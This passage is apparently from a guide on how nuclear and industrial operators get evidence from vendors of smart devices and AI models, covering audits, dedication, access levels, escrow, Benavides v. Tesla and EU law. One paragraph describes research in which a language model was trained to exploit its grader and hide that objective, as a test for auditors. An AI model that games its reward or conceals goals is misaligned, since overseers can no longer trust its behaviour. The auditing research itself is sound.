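| 3 | Techniques suited to SIL 1 | Expected if the operator can get the code | A broader set of other checks, such as extra tests of the running device |
| 2 | Techniques suited to SIL 2 | Expected | Possibly statistical testing, after all reasonable attempts to get the code |
| 1 | Techniques suited to SIL 3 | Expected, along with statistical testing | ONR's guide suggests no substitute |

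ONR offers its list of measures as an example and judges each case separately. The operator may be able to cover a small gap with other evidence, such as staff CVs and qualifications where there is no formal training programme. A larger gap needs new work, possibly by the manufacturer, such as improving design documents so that an assessor can trace each requirement through them.

A certificate from an independent test house can support the case for a less critical device. Parkes adds that the operator should examine the evidence behind the certificate and decide whether it applies to the intended use.

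### Adelard's Class 1 case

*Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, by Guerra, Butler and George, describes how Adelard tried this approach on a Moore Industries temperature transmitter, which reads a temperature sensor and outputs a matching electrical current. Hitachi-GE wanted to show British regulators that it could justify using such devices in a proposed reactor design.

The assessors first agreed with Moore Industries on access to its confidential material. The company then spent a few weeks answering Emphasis, a set of about 400 questions that British nuclear operators developed from IEC 61508. The assessors reviewed the answers, visited the company for three days and found a limited number of gaps, all of which they considered feasible to address.

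They also planned independent checks of four claims: the device does everything required of it, does nothing unexpected, has no typical coding errors, and copes with adverse conditions. They chose analysis tools the manufacturer had not used. For the core measuring software, they wrote a mathematical specification of one fairly complex function and proved that the code met it. They searched the whole program for coding errors, because a flaw anywhere could disturb the measurement. They also examined whether secondary functions, such as those for changing settings, could interfere with the core software.

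The team's tests on the device included a broken sensor wire, a power interruption and inputs far outside the normal range. The proof revealed no errors in the function, and the team found no technical obstacle that would rule out a full assessment.

The study was a pilot, so the assessors carried out each check only far enough to show that it was feasible. Moore Industries knew the nuclear process well and prepared thoroughly. Guerra and colleagues say the assessment would have been impossible without the company's cooperation, and they expect more difficulty with some other suppliers. The case is good evidence that the method can work when a vendor cooperates, but it offers no solution for when a vendor refuses.

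The approach was later used for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. In September 2021, British inspectors watched by video as the plant's designer audited an assessment of a Class 1 smart device and the operator oversaw the audit. The inspectors found the discussions open and took no formal action, but the manufacturer still had to address gaps in the evidence (ONR, 2021). The inspectors were judging how the operator supervised the audit, so they relied on others to examine most of the manufacturer's evidence.

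### Commercial-grade dedication in the United States

In the United States, a buyer can use an ordinary commercial product in a safety-related role after "commercial-grade dedication". Under 10 CFR Part 21, this process requires the buyer or a specialist company to establish reasonable assurance that the product will perform its safety function. The product then counts as equivalent to one made under an Appendix B quality programme.

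The buyer starts with the item's safety function and lists its critical characteristics, which are the properties it needs to perform that function. For a fuse, these might be its size, its rated current and how quickly it blows at twice that current. The buyer then verifies them through some combination of four methods:

1. Test and inspect the item after delivery.
2. Survey the supplier's quality controls.
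3. Watch the supplier make or test the item.
4. Examine the past performance of the item and its supplier.

A buyer can dedicate a fuse without learning any trade secrets, because testing a sample from each batch reveals nearly everything that matters. Software is harder to dedicate, so a 1996 EPRI guideline, which the NRC accepted the following year, adds "dependability" to the physical and performance characteristics that buyers check in digital equipment. Dependability includes the quality of the development process, which the buyer usually needs the vendor's cooperation to assess.

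The company that dedicates an item must also evaluate and report its defects under Part 21, while the manufacturer of the commercial product generally has no such duty. If the pump monitor's vendor discovered that its network misses lubrication faults, Part 21 might not require it to tell the plant. The monitor is probably not safety-related, so the operator would not have to dedicate it but could use the method voluntarily and require defect reports by contract.

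### What carries over to a trained network

Much of the smart-device method works for the computer and ordinary software around a neural network. Assessors can still send a questionnaire, visit the vendor, search the code for errors and disconnect sensors to see what happens. Adelard's team limited its assessment to the functions the plant would use. An assessor could similarly limit approval of the pump monitor to operation between 80 and 100 percent power.

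Engineers can state the temperature transmitter's correct output for every input. For example, if its range is 0 to 400°C and its current runs from 4 to 20 milliamps, 200°C should give 12 milliamps. They can't prove the pump monitor's behaviour correct in the same way, because nobody can write a similar rule for every combination of its 200 readings.

Missing evidence is also harder to replace for a neural network than for a conventional smart device. If a smart device's design documents are missing, Hitachi-GE's method lets the operator analyse the source code to show what the software does. Analysing a network's weights will not reveal which pumps the training data came from or who labelled the faults. Statistical testing can replace code analysis for a Class 2 device, but collecting enough bearing faults to test the version that trips pumps would take decades.

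Whether the pump monitor is a smart device is debatable. IAEA limits the term to devices with a "conceptually simple" function so that people can understand how a device behaves in all conditions, including when it fails. A network with 200 inputs does not meet that aim. However, IAEA says smart devices may include vibration monitors, and a vendor could use that wording to describe its network as an advanced vibration monitor.

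Dedication relies on later units matching the one the buyer examined. Fuses with the same part number should have the same dimensions and rating, but a vendor can retrain a network and sell it under the same product name, so later units may behave differently. The buyer should therefore treat the hash of the model file as a critical characteristic and reject any unit with a different hash.

### What each level of access reveals

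*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a system and examine its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and internal calculations and retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the vendor developed and uses the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

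White-box access makes searching for failures much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to find the smallest change in the readings that would hide a bearing fault. The auditor can calculate how the score responds to each of the 200 inputs, adjust the readings slightly in the most effective direction, and repeat. With only black-box access, a simple version of each step takes 201 queries, one for the original readings and one for each changed input. If the vendor allows 1,000 queries a day, the auditor can complete four steps a day. With the weights, one calculation gives all 200 responses, so the auditor could take thousands of steps in an afternoon.

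An auditor cannot check the vendor's data with the model's weights alone. Casper and colleagues list data evaluation as possible only with outside-the-box access. They also warn that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately. For example, if a runtime monitor blocks some of the pump network's warnings, an auditor who sees only the final alarm cannot tell which part failed.

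*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough. But the paper goes too far in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same version, with the same settings, that the plant uses.

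In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Four teams are a small sample, and a flaw planted in a language model is very different from a weakness in a pump monitor. Still, the successful teams' methods included searching the training data, which supports asking vendors for training data as well as weights.

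### Hosted models and features that arrive by update

A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can replace it without the operator noticing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version answered 84 percent correctly and the June version 51 percent, about the same as guessing. The model behind a plant's document assistant could change just as abruptly between two maintenance jobs.

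Commercial-grade dedication does not suit a hosted model because the operator never receives an item to inspect, but the operator can still watch for changes. If the pump network ran on the vendor's servers, the operator could send it 200 old records every night and compare the scores with those from the approved version. Retraining usually changes nearly every weight, so the scores would probably shift slightly even if no warning changed. The operator should vary the records, because the vendor's server might otherwise return stored answers.

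This test is less sensitive for a language model, whose answers vary even without an update. If an update changes the meaning of 2 percent of answers, a set of 200 questions has a 98 percent chance of including at least one changed answer. If the update changes only one answer in 1,000, the chance is 18 percent, and the test could miss a changed instruction for tightening a bearing cap.

Vendors can also add AI to equipment that the operator bought as ordinary hardware. Suppose a firmware update adds a neural network to the plant's vibration sensors to remove noise, and the network also removes the sharp peaks that indicate bearing damage. The pump monitor's file and hash would stay the same while its inputs changed. Refusing all updates would leave known security flaws unfixed. ONR expects operators to treat a security update as a modification and to involve safety staff in the decision.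 Vendors could make that decision easier by releasing security fixes separately from new AI features.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses built-in AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies in seven countries, including the US. Operational technology is the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

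The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of AI features, list the software components and disclose where the models run. Vendors should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, control how the vendor uses their data, and be able to switch AI features off. The agencies also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

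These are sensible terms for the pump monitor, but the guidance is not binding, and its list of demands on vendors does not include training data, test results or log decoders. The guidance also gives an invented example of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The example lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early, and measures success by downtime, maintenance costs and equipment effectiveness. An operator who copied it might never ask the vendor how many failures the AI misses.

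### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the manufacturer controlled the data about a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He looked away from the road to pick up his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

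The car had compiled what Tesla calls a snapshot. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla typically uses such data to produce videos of what a car's systems detected, processed and commanded before a crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers just after the crash, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database too.

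About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a drive and said the data on it was corrupted. The technician attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding conflicting evidence, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the computer on could have started a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

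For years, Tesla said it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers back from the police and asked a hacker known as greentheonly for help. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but the hacker objected that this could destroy evidence. After the two sides agreed on terms, he examined a forensic copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

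The hacker's video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds of travel at a steady 62 miles an hour. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both sides relied on this evidence, which the jury would not have seen if the police had scrapped the computer.

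Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety over the missing data, while the plaintiffs' lawyers said Tesla had acted deliberately. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence of intent, but she ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Compensatory damages totaled $129 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). Tesla's share was $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, as Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports. Tesla calls the dispute over the data irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably affected the verdict significantly.

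Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* also supports Tesla. The appeals court has not yet ruled.

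In a separate case, another Florida judge was harsher, finding that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders on evidence and imposing sanctions, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla handed over the requested test records in July 2025, four days before a hearing and almost two years after the first order.

Courts can punish a company for withholding evidence, but they may take years and cannot restore data that no longer exist. Skilled outsiders may not help next time either. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. A plant should keep its own readable copy of every record from the start. After an accident, an independent specialist should copy the recorder's memory before anyone switches the recorder on.

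### Contract terms and code escrow

An operator has the most influence over a vendor before signing the purchase contract. In addition to the terms in CISA's guidance, the contract for the pump monitor should require a documented log format and a decoder that works without the vendor. It should also require the vendor to report faults the monitor missed at other plants within a fixed time, keep every version the operator has used, and allow the operator to share evidence with regulators and accident investigators. These duties should still apply if the vendor's business is sold.

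A contract is the cheapest remedy and can cover every item that a vendor might withhold. But a plant that depends on the monitor may hesitate to enforce the contract by suing its only supplier. Holding back part of the price until the vendor delivers the evidence would probably work better than a right to damages later.

With code escrow, the vendor deposits its software with a neutral company, which releases it to the operator after an agreed event, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. For the pump monitor, the deposit has to include the source code, the weights and everything else needed for a replay. The escrow company should test the deposit by replaying ten logged warnings, since otherwise the operator might not discover that a file is missing until it needs that file. The vendor also has to deposit every new version.

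Escrow protects the operator against losing the vendor, but it does little to help the operator decide whether to buy, because the operator usually cannot see the material while the vendor is in business. The contract should therefore list a serious accident as a reason for releasing the material.

### Inspection at the vendor and in secure hardware

Inspecting evidence on the vendor's premises addresses many concerns about trade secrets. Assessors can read the training records and run tests without taking copies, as Adelard's team partly did during its three-day visit. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for models, in which auditors can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights.

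Because the vendor controls the room where the inspection takes place, it might prepare sanitized documents or provide a computer with a different version of the model. Assessors should choose the records themselves, bring their own test faults, and check that the model's hash matches that of the model in the plant. If they may not take notes away, nobody can check their conclusions later, so the vendor should keep a sealed copy of everything they examined. The contract should limit what the vendor may remove from any public report of the inspection. For example, it could let the vendor remove weights and other customers' names, but not failure rates or test conditions. The regulator should receive the unredacted report.

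Secure hardware could let an auditor test a vendor's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test faults to the vendor. The vendor would load its encrypted weights into a protected part of a processor, and the auditor would load the test faults. The processor would sign a statement identifying the exact program and model it ran, then release only an agreed result, such as "43 of 44 faults detected".

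This suits a product test, but it cannot show whether the faults are representative or the labels correct. It also depends on the hardware being secure. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needed physical access to the computer, so neither the vendor nor the auditor should keep it.

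### Powers under European law

If the pump monitor counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, Article 13 requires its instructions to explain, where relevant, how the operator can collect, store and interpret the logs. That should make it harder for the vendor to withhold a decoder. Article 25 requires companies that supply the vendor with parts of the system, such as a pre-trained model, to agree in writing to give the vendor the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act.

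Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can have full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. The article does not specify whether source code includes model weights. Annex VII mentions a trained model's parameters, but it covers assessments by notified bodies, which the Act does not require for critical infrastructure.

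The powers in Article 74 would help an AI authority far more than the operator, which cannot use them. A nuclear regulator could not use them either unless its government also made it the responsible authority. The duties under Articles 13 and 25 begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, gives injured people another way to get evidence. If a manufacturer refuses a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This rule might have mattered in a case like *Benavides*. It would help less after an accident at a power plant, because the directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international liability conventions, and companies cannot use it to claim for their own losses.

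### Refusing to buy

The only remedy that needs no cooperation from the vendor is to refuse to buy a product that the operator cannot check. The refusal is most credible when the operator has an alternative. For the pumps, it could keep its inspections, use the fixed vibration alarm, or buy a simpler monitor with fewer sensors and a published method. It could also build a monitor from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, although Case Lackner and Zarka caution that weights alone give little insight into how a model works.

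If the operator refuses the product, the plant may miss faults that the network would have caught. Refusal may also be impractical for a component with no analogue replacement. The operator could instead accept the product in a smaller role. For example, if the vendor withholds its training data, the operator might let the monitor give warnings but not rely on it to reduce inspections.

Of these remedies, the best starting point seems to be a contract that makes part of the price depend on delivery of the evidence, along with escrow to preserve old versions and a test before purchase that the vendor hasn't seen. The buyer should be able to refuse the system until the vendor has delivered the evidence.
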